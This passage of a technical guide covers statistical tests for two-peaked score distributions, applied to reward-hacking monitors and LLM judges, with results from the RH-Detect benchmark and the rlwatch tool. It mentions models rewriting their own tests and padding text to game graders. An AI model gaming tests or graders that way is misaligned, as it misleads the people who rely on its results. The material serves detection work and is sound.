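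Neither change affects the AUROC, because it depends only on which of two rollouts scores higher. Smithson lists this among the AUROC's advantages in *The Receiver Operating Characteristic Area Under the Curve*, along with its insensitivity to the base rate. A gate can also stay the same, since a threshold of 0 on the raw output flags the same rollouts as a threshold of 0.5 on the score. But the number of peaks depends on the scale. Replacing each score with its percentile rank, for example, spaces the rollouts evenly from 0 to 100 and removes every peak, unless many scores are tied. Two peaks in the squashed scores are therefore poor evidence of two populations unless they also appear in the raw outputs, and even then a statistical test has to rule out chance.

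### What judges' scores look like

*RH-Detect* shows how much score distributions differ between judges. The benchmark combines parts of eleven public datasets into 92,761 rows in a common format. In the main experiment, six language models judged up to 5,021 responses and agent transcripts from six of the datasets. About half of these responses and transcripts were hacks. The judges saw each one without its source or label and rated the probability that it showed reward hacking from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as a flag.

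| Judge | AUROC | Honest examples flagged | Distribution of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | Honest near 0, hacks near 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | Honest near 0, hacks near 100 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | Honest spread widely |

For the two stronger judges, the groups at either end of the scale mostly match the labels. This is better evidence than two peaks alone, but the dataset makes the division easier to see. Half of its rollouts are hacks, while a batch from early training might contain one in a thousand. In School of Reward Hacks, the largest of the six sources, the hacks came from prompts designed to elicit them, and most had a clean response to the same prompt for comparison.

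The match was weaker on METR's MALT and on TRACE, another set of agent transcripts with human-checked labels (unrelated to the reasoning-effort detector of that name). On these two sources combined, AUROC was 0.878 for Qwen and 0.902 for Gemini, compared with 0.978 for both on the other four. If the scores were normal with equal standard deviations, separation would fall from 2.8 standard deviations to 1.6 for Qwen and 1.8 for Gemini, which is too little for two peaks. The cause is uncertain because the two groups of sources also differ in length, format and type of hack.

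GPT-5 Nano did better on the MALT and TRACE transcripts than its overall score distribution would suggest. Its accuracy on those transcripts was 83.0%, compared with 80.2% for Qwen and 82.5% for Gemini, and its AUROC was 0.871. A developer who chose a judge for its tidy overall score distribution would have gained little on these transcripts, the closest in the experiment to real agent work.

Extreme scores can also reflect misplaced confidence. Another *RH-Detect* experiment trained the model Qwen3.5-4B to answer YES for a hack and NO for a clean response. Its score was the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, which is the same squashing function applied to the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The experimenters tested the model on each source after training it on the other five. On average, training raised the AUROC from 0.859 to 0.895, but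 it also raised the log loss, which penalizes confident errors heavily, from 0.550 to 1.373. The model ranked examples better overall but became much more confident in some of its mistakes. On School of Reward Hacks, the ranking also got worse, and the AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.729.

### Is misbehavior a category or a matter of degree?

Agreement with labels is only as informative as the labels, and a yes-or-no label assumes that each transcript either is misbehavior or isn't. This is reasonable for some hacks. In Countdown-Code, the *RH-Detect* source in which a model can rewrite its own tests, a transcript counts as a hack exactly when the rewritten test file lacks a particular check. The reward can reinforce this division, because tampering with the check helps a model pass only if it disables the check completely.

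Other hacks vary by degree. One *RH-Detect* example is a recommendation letter that an automatic grader scores partly by its number of positive words. A model can add any number of superlatives, and there is no clear point at which enthusiasm becomes gaming. The midpoint of Wong and colleagues' judge scale is meant for such mixed cases. *RH-Detect* lists the lack of severity grades among its limitations. When its developers later added CheatBench, another set of agent transcripts, they left 41 failed attempts to cheat out of the yes-or-no labels. Excluding such cases makes the categories look more distinct than they would in training, where a gate must also handle failed attempts.

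Psychologists have long debated the same question about mental disorders. Paul Meehl argued that some conditions are true categories, or taxa, and that an inherited liability to schizophrenia was one of them. He and others developed methods for finding such categories, known as taxometrics. One method, MAXCOV, looks for a category without counting peaks. It needs three measurements that differ between the groups but are unrelated within each group. A researcher sorts people by one measurement, divides them into slices, and calculates how strongly the other two rise and fall together (their covariance) within each slice.

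If a slice contains a share q of people from the category, the covariance is q(1 − q) times the product of the differences between the groups' means on the two measurements. If both differences are 2, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 4 = 0.36 in a slice with 10% from the category, 1.0 at 50%, and 0.36 at 90%. Across slices, the covariance therefore rises and then falls if there is a category, but stays flat if there is a single continuum with normally distributed measurements.

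A developer could try this with three monitors, but the assumptions are demanding. If all three scores depend on solution length, they will be correlated even among honest rollouts. If misbehavior is rare, it may not reach 50% in any slice, and the curve would then rise only at one end. A skewed continuum can produce the same rise.

Later taxometric studies compared their curves with simulations of both a category and a continuum. *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 317 findings from such studies, and those favoring a continuum outnumbered those favoring a category five to one. Earlier studies without the simulations had found categories much more often. A few conditions, including autism and problem gambling, remained plausible categories. This doesn't settle the question for language models, but it is a reason not to infer a category just because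 something has a name and a diagnostic threshold. The answer may also differ by type of hack, with rewritten tests forming a category and padded prose falling on a continuum.

How to measure agreement between reviewers depends on whether misbehavior has two true states or lies on a continuum. Suppose two reviewers each label half of a batch as misbehaving and agree on 80% of the rollouts. R Documentation recommends the phi coefficient for data with two true states, and here it is 0.60. If the reviewers have instead cut a continuum in two, the tetrachoric correlation estimates how closely their underlying judgments agree, and for the same labels it is 0.81.

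The choice of gate also depends on whether misbehavior is a category or a matter of degree. If it is a category, a rollout near the threshold belongs on one side or the other, and a better monitor could show which. If it is a matter of degree, developers would still have to decide how much is too much even with a perfect monitor, and a penalty that grows with the score would treat two nearly identical rollouts more consistently than a sharp cutoff would.

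## Which tests look for two peaks, and what does each miss?

A batch of monitor scores can show two peaks by chance, and a histogram can gain or lose a peak when its bars change width. A test of unimodality addresses both problems. It computes a test statistic that measures how far the scores depart from a single peak, then compares it with the values from simulated samples of a one-peaked distribution. The p-value is the share of simulated samples that depart from one peak at least as much as the real scores do. Developers usually reject the hypothesis of a single peak if the p-value is below 0.05. A high p-value doesn't establish that there is only one peak, because the test may be too weak to detect another.

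Suppose half the scores in a large batch are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 and the other half between 0.8 and 1. Every method in this section flags this batch. The methods disagree when the groups overlap, differ greatly in size or contain only a few distinct values.

### Hartigan's dip test

The dip test, which the statisticians John and Pamela Hartigan published in 1985, uses the cumulative distribution F(x), the share of scores at or below x. If the scores have one peak, the graph of F gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the distance from the observed graph to the nearest graph G with that shape:

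D = the minimum over all one-peaked G of the maximum over x of |F(x) − G(x)|.

In the example, F rises from 0 to 0.5 between the scores 0 and 0.2, stays level until 0.8, and then rises to 1. A one-peaked distribution can't produce two steep rises with a flat stretch between them. Between 0 and 1, the nearest graph that a one-peaked distribution can produce is a straight line.

| Score | Observed F | Nearest one-peaked G | Gap |
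|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.1875 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6875 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8125 | 0.1875 |

Tilting or shifting the line would widen at least one of the four gaps, so the dip is 0.1875. The largest possible dip is 0.25, which a distribution approaches when half its values are concentrated at one point and half at another.

To obtain a p-value, the developer draws many samples of the same size from a uniform distribution and counts how many have a dip at least as large as the scores' dip. If 12 of 1,000 uniform samples do, the p-value is 0.012. *The UU-test for Statistical Modeling of Unimodal Data* (2020) describes this calculation. The uniform distribution is flat, so a little random bunching can look like a peak. *Incorporating User's Preference into Attributed Graph Clustering* (2020) explains that its dips tend to be larger than those of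 other one-peaked distributions, which makes it the cautious choice.

This caution makes the test insensitive. *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass* (Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal, 2016) reports results for 500 samples of 1,000 observations from each of ten one-peaked distributions. A well-calibrated test at the 5% level would wrongly reject a single peak in about 5% of the samples. The dip test did so in at most 0.2% of the samples from each distribution.

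The dip test is particularly weak at detecting small groups. If 5% of the scores lie far above the rest, F rises by only 0.05 when it reaches them. A one-peaked graph can pass through the middle of this rise, so the dip is at most about 0.025, however far away the group lies. With 200 scores, a dip must exceed about 0.034 to be significant at the 5% level. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues tested a distribution of this kind, with a tight 5% group almost five standard deviations above the main group's mean. The dip test did not reject the hypothesis of a single peak in any of 500 samples of 200 points each.

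### Z-Dip and very large batches

Because dips shrink as samples grow, a dip of 0.03 may be ordinary in one batch and highly significant in a larger one. Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti (2025), in *Z-Dip*, standardize the dip by subtracting the average dip of uniform samples of the same size and dividing by the standard deviation of those dips. They estimated both from 20,000 uniform samples at each of 183 sample sizes. A Z-Dip above 1.85 corresponds roughly to significance at the 5% level for any sample size. This rule disagreed with the ordinary dip test in only 110 of 1,120,000 simulated samples, so it misses the same kinds of two-peaked distributions.

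Z-Dip is convenient for deciding whether to reject a single peak, but it doesn't measure how distinct the peaks are. When a second peak is real, Z-Dip grows with the square root of the sample size, because the dip settles at a fixed value while the standard deviation in the denominator keeps shrinking. For one two-peaked mixture in the simulations, the average Z-Dip rose from 5.5 in samples of 20 to 50 observations to 67 in samples of more than 1,000.

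Larger samples don't make the dip test find false peaks, because random fluctuations shrink as fast as the test's cutoff does. Di Martino and colleagues also warn that in large samples, noise or slight skewness alone leads the test to reject one-peaked distributions, but their own simulations don't support this. In 88,000 samples of more than 1,000 scores from a normal distribution, the rejection rate rounded to zero. A larger sample can, however, reveal real peaks that are too small to matter. In one of their examples, a tiny second peak was significant with 100,000 scores but not with 1,000.

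They propose to solve this by averaging the Z-Dip over random subsets, for instance 30 subsets of 100 scores. This can hide the rare misbehavior a developer is looking for, because if 1% of rollouts misbehave, a subset of 100 scores includes on average only one from a misbehaving rollout.

### Silverman's test

Bernard Silverman's 1981 test smooths the histogram by replacing each score with a bell curve and adding the curves together. The bandwidth h is the standard deviation of each bell curve. A small bandwidth gives a jagged line with many peaks, which merge as the bandwidth grows. The test statistic is the critical bandwidth, the smallest one that leaves a single peak.

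For two equal normal groups with standard deviations of 1 and means 4 apart, smoothing with bandwidth h increases each group's standard deviation to √(1 + h²). The two peaks merge when the means are twice this standard deviation apart, so 4 = 2√(1 + h²) and the critical bandwidth is √3, or 1.73. The critical bandwidth is about 0.40 in the example with scores near 0 and 1, and it would be close to zero for a large sample from a single normal distribution.

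To find out whether the critical bandwidth is unusually large, the test uses a bootstrap, which generates new samples from the data:

1. Smooth the scores with the critical bandwidth, which gives a curve that just barely has one peak.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size by picking scores at random, with repeats allowed, and adding normal noise with standard deviation h to each.
3. Shrink the new sample slightly, because the added noise has increased its variance.
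4. Find the critical bandwidth of the new sample, and repeat the process several hundred times.

The p-value is the share of new samples whose critical bandwidth is at least as large as the original sample's. The bell-shaped curves matter because a larger bandwidth then never adds a peak. Other shapes can make the critical bandwidth harder to define, because a larger bandwidth can add peaks.

Hall and York proved in 2001 that this bootstrap doesn't reproduce the true behavior of the critical bandwidth, even in large samples. In practice, the original test rarely rejects a single peak. Their version makes rejection easier by multiplying the observed critical bandwidth by a correction factor, about 1.13 at the 5% level, before the comparison. It also counts peaks only within an interval that the developer chooses. *Bump hunting with non-Gaussian kernels* points out that without such a limit,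 a few stray scores in the tails can determine the critical bandwidth. For squashed probe scores, 0 to 1 is a natural interval, but the raw outputs have no natural limits. Squashing can also create or remove peaks, so the choice of scale matters for every test here.

### Excess mass

The excess mass test measures the area between the density curve and a horizontal line at height λ, counting area below the line as negative. It compares the most area that one interval can capture with the most that two separate intervals can capture. If the density has two peaks, two intervals can capture more because they can skip the valley between the peaks. The test statistic is the largest difference across all values of λ.

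In the running example, the density is 2.5 over each block of scores and 0 between them.

- Two intervals, one for each block, capture an area of 1 − 0.4λ.
- One interval can cover a single block, which captures 0.5 − 0.2λ, or stretch from 0 to 1, which captures 1 − λ because it must include the valley.
- The advantage of two intervals is therefore the smaller of 0.5 − 0.2λ and 0.6λ. It is largest at λ = 0.625, where both equal 0.375.

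This is twice the dip of 0.1875, and 0.625 is the slope of the straight line in the dip calculation. For a single peak, the two statistics always agree up to a constant factor, so the excess mass test with uniform calibration is equivalent to the dip test and can improve on it only by using a different calibration.

Cheng and Hall showed in 1998 that in large samples, the statistic's behavior under a single peak depends only on how sharply the density curves at its peak, relative to its height there. They estimate this relative curvature and draw the simulated samples from a standard distribution with the same value. That distribution can fit the real scores poorly away from the peak, for example if the scores are skewed.

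Other methods draw the simulated samples from a one-peaked curve fitted to the scores. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015), a study of animal ornaments, calibrated the dip test with Silverman's curve, which is smoothed just enough to have one peak. In small samples, this found two peaks more readily than the uniform calibration did. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues start from the same curve but reshape it around the peak, because smoothing with the critical bandwidth doesn't estimate the peak's sharpness reliably. Their method also works for larger numbers of peaks, so a developer can test for one peak, then two, and so on until the test no longer rejects.

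Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues applied this procedure to the thickness of 485 Mexican stamps from 1872, printed on several kinds of paper. An early study had inferred two kinds of paper from a histogram, and a later one found seven groups with Silverman's test. The new test rejected one, two and three peaks but not four (p = 0.506). They suggest that a few unusually thick stamps explain the extra peaks found with Silverman's test.

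### How often the tests are wrong

Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues ran all these tests on the same simulated data at the 5% level. The false alarm column gives the lowest and highest rejection rates across the ten one-peaked distributions, with 1,000 observations per sample. The other columns show how often each test correctly rejected a single peak with 200 observations.

| Test | False alarms | Two equal, well-separated groups | One narrow and one broad peak | Distant group of 5% |
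|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dip test | 0–0.2% | 100% | 49% | 0% |
| Silverman, original | 0–0.8% | 40% | 3% | 37% |
| Silverman, Hall and York | 2.8–11.8% | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Excess mass, Cheng and Hall | 1.0–11.2% | 100% | 93% | 5% |
| Excess mass, Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues | 2.0–5.2% | 100% | 75% | 28% |

The Hall and York version is the most useful of these for finding a small group of unusual scores, if the developer can fix the interval in advance. Its highest false alarm rate, like Cheng and Hall's, came from a one-peaked distribution with an almost flat top. The newest test controls false alarms best but is less sensitive. Another bootstrap test, by Fisher and Marron, was unreliable. It wrongly found more than one peak in 37% of samples of 50 from a heavy-tailed distribution with one peak.

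*Macros to Conduct Tests of Multimodality in SAS* (2018) states that Silverman's test is more powerful than the dip test in moderate to large samples. In the table, which test is more powerful depends on the calibration and the shape of the data. The original Silverman test did better than the dip test on the distant group but much worse on the two equal groups.

The two tests disagreed in a recent case with unequal groups. *Measuring and Decomposing Mode Separation via the Canonical Diffusion* (Tolkowsky, Meidler and Zuk, 2026) analyzes an image generator's portraits of an elderly person to find the direction in the image features along which they split most clearly into types. The portraits' positions along this direction had a lopsided distribution. The dip test did not reject a single peak (p = 0.234), but Silverman's test did (p < 0.002). The direction largely separated men from women,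 with a rank correlation of 0.90, which supports Silverman's result.

Tolkowsky and colleagues conclude that the dip test suits symmetric distributions and Silverman's test suits asymmetric ones, and they report both when the choice is unclear. A developer should choose the test before looking at the scores, since running both and keeping the lower p-value raises the chance of a false positive. A simple correction for running both is to require a p-value below 0.025 from either test, a threshold the portrait result easily meets.

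Overlapping groups are hard for any of these tests to detect. In *critband*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared their software for finding critical bandwidths with an established package on twelve simulated mixtures. Two of the mixtures, "barely separated" and "near unimodal", are the same distribution on different scales, with equal normal groups 2.5 standard deviations apart. With 600 observations from each, the established package's test gave p-values of 0.251 and 0.055. The distribution has two peaks, with a valley 13% lower than the peaks, so the test missed them both times, although Zhang and Wang count both results as correct failures to reject a single peak. The gap between the two results also shows how much the p-value can vary between samples from one distribution.

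### The folding test

Siffer and colleagues introduced the folding test in 2018 as a fast method for data that arrive continuously. It replaces each score x with its distance from a pivot s, |x − s|, which folds the number line at s. If the scores form two groups, folding between them lays one on top of the other and greatly reduces the variance. The test uses the pivot that reduces the variance most and divides the remaining variance by the original. This ratio is 1/4 for a uniform distribution, so the test multiplies it by 4 and treats a result below 1 as a sign of more than one peak. Simulated uniform samples determine how far below 1 the result must be for significance.

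In the running example, folding at 0.5 turns the two blocks into one block of distances between 0.3 and 0.5. The variance falls from 0.163 to 0.0033, and the folding statistic is 0.08.

The test can fail even when the groups don't overlap. Suppose a judge gives one third of rollouts a 0, one third a 5 and one third a 10. Folding at 5 puts the two outer groups together but leaves the middle group apart from them, so the variance falls only from 16.7 to 5.6 and the statistic is 1.33. The best pivot lowers the statistic to exactly 1, which still counts as a single peak. *A Note on the Folding Test of Unimodality* (Becquart, Archimbaud and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem also occurs with other numbers of groups and with asymmetric groups. In one of its examples, five equally common values produce a statistic of 1.07.

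Their correction folds the scores again if the first fold finds a single peak. In the judge example, folding at 5 leaves distances of 0 and 5, and a second fold at 2.5 makes them all equal, so the statistic is 0. In 100 simulated samples of 1,000 scores from three narrow normal groups, the original test found a single peak every time, the double folding test did so 4 times, and the dip test never did. Becquart and colleagues checked numerically that double folding works for any mixture of three distinct values, but for other distributions this remains a conjecture.

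Both versions are also weak when two groups overlap. Two equal normal groups 3 standard deviations apart have a clear valley between their peaks, but the folding statistic is 1.01. A second fold doesn't help because the folded scores form a single hump. More data wouldn't help either, since 1.01 is the statistic's true value for this distribution. The dip test would detect the valley in a large enough sample.

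### The bimodality coefficient

Some analysts skip the simulations and compare a single number with a fixed cutoff. The bimodality coefficient is

(skewness² + 1) / kurtosis.

The bimodality coefficient is calculated from skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis, which measures how much of its variation comes from extreme values (a normal distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 3). The usual rule is to infer two peaks if the coefficient exceeds 0.555, its approximate value for a uniform distribution. The coefficient is 0.33 for a normal distribution and reaches its maximum of 1 when all the values lie at two points. It is 0.93 for the running example.

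The rule can fail when scores are skewed. An exponential distribution has one peak, at 0, and falls steadily from there. Its skewness is 2 and its kurtosis is 9, so its coefficient is 5/9, the same as for a uniform distribution. A gamma distribution with shape parameter 0.5 also falls steadily from 0, but has a longer tail. Its squared skewness is 8 and its kurtosis is 15, so its coefficient is 9/15 = 0.60 and the rule wrongly indicates a second peak. Monitor scores can have this shape if most honest rollouts score near 0 and a few score much higher.

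The coefficient can also miss real peaks. For two equal normal groups 3 standard deviations apart, it is only 0.49. The groups must be about 3.7 standard deviations apart before it reaches the cutoff, although two peaks appear well before that. A larger sample makes the estimate of the coefficient more precise but corrects neither error.

### Ashman's D

Ashman's D takes two groups as given. Its general formula, which allows for unequal standard deviations, is

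D = √2 × |μ₁ − μ₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the groups' means and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. In the running example, the means are 0.8 apart and each standard deviation is 0.058, so D is 13.9. It has no null hypothesis and no p-value, so it tests nothing, and even the two halves of a single normal distribution pass its usual cutoff.

D also doesn't account for group sizes. If 5% of rollouts come from a group whose mean is 3 standard deviations above the others', D is 3, but the combined scores have only one peak. D reasonably describes how far apart two groups are once other evidence has shown that they exist.

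### Ratings in whole numbers

The dip test and Silverman's test assume continuous scores, in which ties are rare. A judge that returns whole numbers from 0 to 10 violates this assumption. Suppose it gives 100 rollouts these ratings:

| Rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 5 |

The ratings have one peak, at 3. But the observed cumulative distribution jumps by 0.20 at rating 2 and again at rating 4, and a one-peaked cumulative distribution can jump only at its peak. Any one-peaked distribution must differ from the observed one by at least 0.10 near one of these jumps, so the dip is at least 0.10. Fewer than 5% of samples of 100 drawn from a uniform distribution have a dip above about 0.05, so the test strongly rejects a single peak. A larger batch makes this worse, because the jumps stay the same size while the cutoff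 falls.

Silverman's test has a similar problem with rounded ratings. Two equally tall spikes one point apart merge only when the bandwidth reaches half a point, so the critical bandwidth stops shrinking as the batch grows. The test adds noise to its bootstrap samples, so they are not rounded, and in a large batch they need less smoothing than the real ratings. The test therefore rejects a single peak.

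A simple remedy is to add a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to each rating. This spreads each spike over the range of values that would round to it, so the histogram of the ratings in the table becomes a series of steps with one peak. The p-value depends on the random numbers, so the developer should repeat the procedure several times. The noise should be no wider than the rounding interval, or it may fill in a real valley between two peaks.

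The developer can also round the simulated samples to the judge's scale after drawing them from a smooth one-peaked curve fitted to the ratings, and then calculate the test statistic for each sample. Rounding gives the simulated ratings the same kind of ties as the real ones.

Neither remedy corrects for a judge that overuses certain numbers. On a scale from 0 to 100, a judge might often give 70 and 80 but rarely any number between them. Adding noise of up to half a point either way leaves two spikes. Noise of up to five points either way would merge them, but it would also hide any real valley of about that width. A developer could estimate which numbers the judge overuses from separate honest rollouts and build that pattern into the simulated ratings, but this fails if the judge overuses different numbers when rating misbehavior. Estimating the pattern from the batch under test is circular,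 because a real second peak would then count as part of the pattern.

Averaging several ratings of the same rollout gives a finer scale. With five ratings each, the steps are 0.2 points instead of 1. This takes five times as many runs, and it doesn't help if the judge gives the same number every time. If the probability of each possible rating is available, the developer can average the ratings weighted by those probabilities, which needs only one run. But the results can still cluster at a few numbers if the judge puts nearly all the probability on one rating.

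When a judge rarely uses the middle of its scale, as METR found in its tests, a statistical test may correctly reject a single peak only because of how the judge assigns scores. To check this directly, researchers can have the judge rate examples whose severity people have varied in small steps. If the ratings still jump from one end of the scale to the other, the gap comes from the judge.

*The bixplot* (Montalcini and Rousseeuw, 2026) describes a plotting tool that is partly protected against tied ratings. The tool divides data into clusters only if there are at least 30 observations and the dip test rejects a single peak at the 1% level. By default, each cluster must contain at least three distinct values, so a group of identical ratings can't form a cluster by itself. But the dip test runs first, and ties may already have caused it to reject a single peak.

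### The dip test in a training log

rlwatch's *Reward hacking proxy*, a help page for a tool that monitors training logs, describes the dip test as a warning sign of reward hacking. The tool collects up to 200 individual rewards and runs the test at every training step. If the p-value is below 0.05, it warns that the rewards may have split into a normal group and a hacked group. Its main check is a separate one that looks for a sudden increase in the variance of the rewards.

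The dip test is a poor fit for many reward functions. If a correct solution earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the rewards have two peaks whenever the model solves some problems and fails others. When 30% of 200 solutions are correct, the dip is 0.15, more than four times the cutoff of about 0.034. Even 14 correct solutions out of 200 trigger a warning without any reward hacking. rlwatch suggests a stricter significance level of 0.01 or 0.001 to reduce false alarms, but at a 30% success rate the p-value is far below both.

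The test works better on continuous rewards, but it would miss a few hacks among 200 rewards because the group would be too small. If the standard software for the test is missing, rlwatch uses a rough approximation that, according to its documentation, is unreliable in borderline cases. The documentation also recommends reading the model's responses after a warning, which is the only step here that can identify a hack.

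### Comparison of the methods

| Method | Result for the two-block example | Compared with | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dip test | 0.19 | Uniform samples | Misses small groups; false alarms with tied scores |
| Z-Dip | Grows with the sample size | Cutoff of 1.85 | Same as the dip test; not a measure of how distinct the peaks are |
| Silverman, original | 0.40 | Bootstrap samples from the smoothed scores | Rarely rejects; sensitive to stray scores and ties |
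| Silverman, Hall and York | 0.40 | The same, with a correction factor | Needs an interval fixed in advance; false alarms with flat-topped distributions and ties |
| Excess mass, Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues | 0.375 | Samples from a one-peaked curve fitted to the scores | Often misses a small, distant group; also assumes continuous scores |
| Folding test | 0.08 | Uniform samples, for which the true value is 1 | Misses some sets of three or more groups, and two overlapping groups |
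| Double folding test | 0.08 | The same | Misses two overlapping groups |
| Bimodality coefficient | 0.93 | Cutoff of 0.555 | Flags skewed distributions with one peak; misses overlapping groups |
| Ashman's D | 13.9 | Cutoff of 2 | Assumes that there are two groups; ignores their sizes |

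## When does a better two-component fit show two populations?

Two populations of rollouts can produce a single peak, so a test for peaks can't establish how many populations there are. A developer can instead fit the scores once with a single normal distribution and once with a mixture of two, then check whether the mixture improves the fit by more than chance would explain. This can reveal groups that overlap too much to form two peaks. But the comparison assumes that each population's scores follow a normal distribution. When they don't, a second component can improve the fit even though there is only one population.

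### Fitting two components

A mixture of two normal distributions has the density

f(x) = (1 − w) φ(x; μ₁, σ₁) + w φ(x; μ₂, σ₂),

where φ(x; μ, σ) is the height at x of the normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and w is the second component's share of the rollouts. The mixture has five parameters, while a single normal distribution has two. The best parameters are those with the highest likelihood, which is the product of the densities at all the observed scores. Software works with the logarithm of this product, the log-likelihood.

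A single normal distribution has the highest likelihood when its mean and standard deviation match those of the scores. The mixture has no such formula, so software uses expectation-maximization (EM), which alternates between two steps. Suppose a probe's raw outputs are −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the starting guess is two equally weighted components with means of 0 and 3 and standard deviations of 1.

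1. The expectation step calculates the probability that each score came from each component. At a score of 2, the high component's curve is 4.5 times as high as the low component's, so the probability of the high component is 4.5/5.5, or 82%.
2. The maximization step recalculates the components, with each score counting partly toward both. The score of 2 counts as 0.82 of a rollout in the high component and 0.18 in the low one.

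| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the high component | 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 82% | 99% | 99.9% |

After one round, the high component's mean moves from 3 to 2.93, the low component's mean moves from 0 to 0.07, and both standard deviations fall to 0.94. The software repeats the two steps until the likelihood stops rising. K-means instead assigns each score entirely to one group.

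EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can stop at a local maximum, so the result can depend on the starting values. *Extensive fluvial surfaces at the East Antarctic margin have modulated ice-sheet evolution* uses a mixture to look for groups among 31 flat surfaces. It picks the first starting mean at random from the data and favors distant points for the others. A developer should run EM from several starting points and keep the fit with the highest likelihood.

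The highest likelihood can also be meaningless. If one component's mean equals a score and its standard deviation shrinks toward zero, the density at that score grows without limit, and so does the likelihood. This is likely with judge scores, because hundreds of rollouts may share a rating of 0 and one component can narrow around them. Setting a minimum standard deviation prevents this.

### Testing one component against two

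A single normal distribution is a special case of the mixture, so the best mixture never fits worse. The likelihood ratio statistic measures how much better it fits:

Λ = 2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁),

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the highest log-likelihoods with one and two components. For many pairs of models, Λ follows a chi-squared distribution when the simpler model is true, with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. The mixture has three extra parameters, so this rule would give a cutoff of 7.81 at the 5% level.

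The rule doesn't apply here. It requires the simpler model to match exactly one setting of the larger model's parameters, away from the edge of their allowed range, but a single normal distribution matches infinitely many settings of the mixture. If w is 0, no rollouts come from the second component, so its mean and standard deviation can take any value. If the two components are identical, w can take any value. Statisticians say that these parameters vanish under the null hypothesis.

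EM can place the second component wherever the scores bunch together by chance. If this search were equivalent to 20 independent tests at the 5% level, at least one would be significant by chance 64% of the time. Chen, Li and Liu (2018), in *Homogeneity testing under finite location-scale mixtures*, trace the recognition of this problem to a 1985 paper by Ghosh and Sen. *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings* (2022) reviews later work on the distribution that replaces the chi-squared. Under suitable conditions, Λ behaves in large samples like the square of a random curve's highest value, which makes cutoffs hard to calculate.

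The EM-test restricts the search by starting from a few preset values of w and running a fixed number of EM rounds from each. Li, Chen and Marriott introduced it in 2008, and *Hypothesis test for normal mixture models* (2009) applies it to normal mixtures. If the normal components may have different standard deviations, the test statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom in large samples, so the cutoff is 5.99. Chen and colleagues extended the test to components with other shapes, and they find those cutoffs numerically.

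The parametric bootstrap is more general and needs no theory about cutoffs. It simulates what Λ looks like when there is only one component:

1. Fit one component and two components to the real scores, and calculate Λ.
2. Draw a simulated sample of the same size from the fitted single normal distribution.
3. Fit both models to the simulated sample, with the same software, number of starts and minimum standard deviation, and calculate its Λ.
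4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Add 1 to the number of simulated values at least as large as the real Λ, and divide by 1,000 to get the p-value.

*Testing the Order of Multivariate Normal Mixture Models* (2019) proves that the bootstrap is valid for normal mixtures. *The Emergence of Three Human Development Clubs* uses it with 1,000 samples per test and increases the number of components one at a time, testing two against three only after rejecting one. The paper's reason for using the bootstrap over the criteria below is that it adds a component only when there is clear evidence against the smaller number.

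A low p-value here means one normal distribution describes the scores poorly. The scores could still come from a single population whose distribution isn't normal.

### BIC, ICL and held-out likelihood

Many analysts skip the test and penalize the mixture for its extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion is

BIC = −2ℓ + k ln n,

where k is the number of parameters and n is the number of scores. The model with the lower BIC wins. (Some software reverses the sign, as *Model-Based Clustering with Measurement or Estimation Errors* does, so that the higher value wins.) The mixture's three extra parameters cost 3 ln n, so Λ must exceed 20.7 with 1,000 scores and 27.6 with 10,000. This is much stricter than the invalid chi-squared cutoff, so BIC seldom adds a component to data that really are normal.

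The integrated completed likelihood, ICL, adds a penalty for overlap. Each score adds twice the entropy of its component probabilities from the expectation step, −2[r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)], where r is the probability of the high component. A score with a 99% probability of belonging to one component adds 0.11, while a score split 82% to 18% adds 0.94. ICL therefore selects two components only when most scores clearly belong to one or the other.

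BIC and ICL can favor different models. *Profiling phubbing practitioners using machine learning* looked for types among people who ignore their companions in favor of a phone. Its best one-component model had a BIC of 32,273 and its best five-component model had a BIC of 32,045, so BIC, where lower is better, clearly favored five components. But the five components overlapped so much that their ICL was 33,528. The one-component model has no overlap to penalize, so its ICL stayed at 32,273, more than 1,200 lower. The study kept five components as a description of how people varied and warned against treating them as sharply separated clusters.

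ICL is more relevant to a gate, because a threshold works poorly when the components overlap heavily. But it can miss real populations. If two groups' scores overlapped as much as men's and women's heights do, ICL would heavily penalize the two-component fit even though both groups exist.

Held-out likelihood replaces the penalty with a prediction test. The developer sets aside some of the scores, fits both models to the rest, and compares the log densities that the models assign to the held-out scores. The average difference per score is in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. Cross-validation repeats the test so that each part of the data is held out once. If the batch contains 16 responses to each prompt, the developer should hold out all the responses to a prompt together, because they tend to be similar.

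A mixture can fit held-out scores better than a single normal distribution even when there aren't two populations, because it only has to be closer to the true distribution. Fitting noise alone can't give it this advantage, since the noise in the held-out scores is different.

### When the scores are skewed

Suppose every rollout is honest and the scores follow an exponential distribution, with most near 0 and a long tail of higher ones. The scores come from one population and have one peak, but a two-component mixture can still use a narrow component for the scores near 0 and a broad one for the tail.

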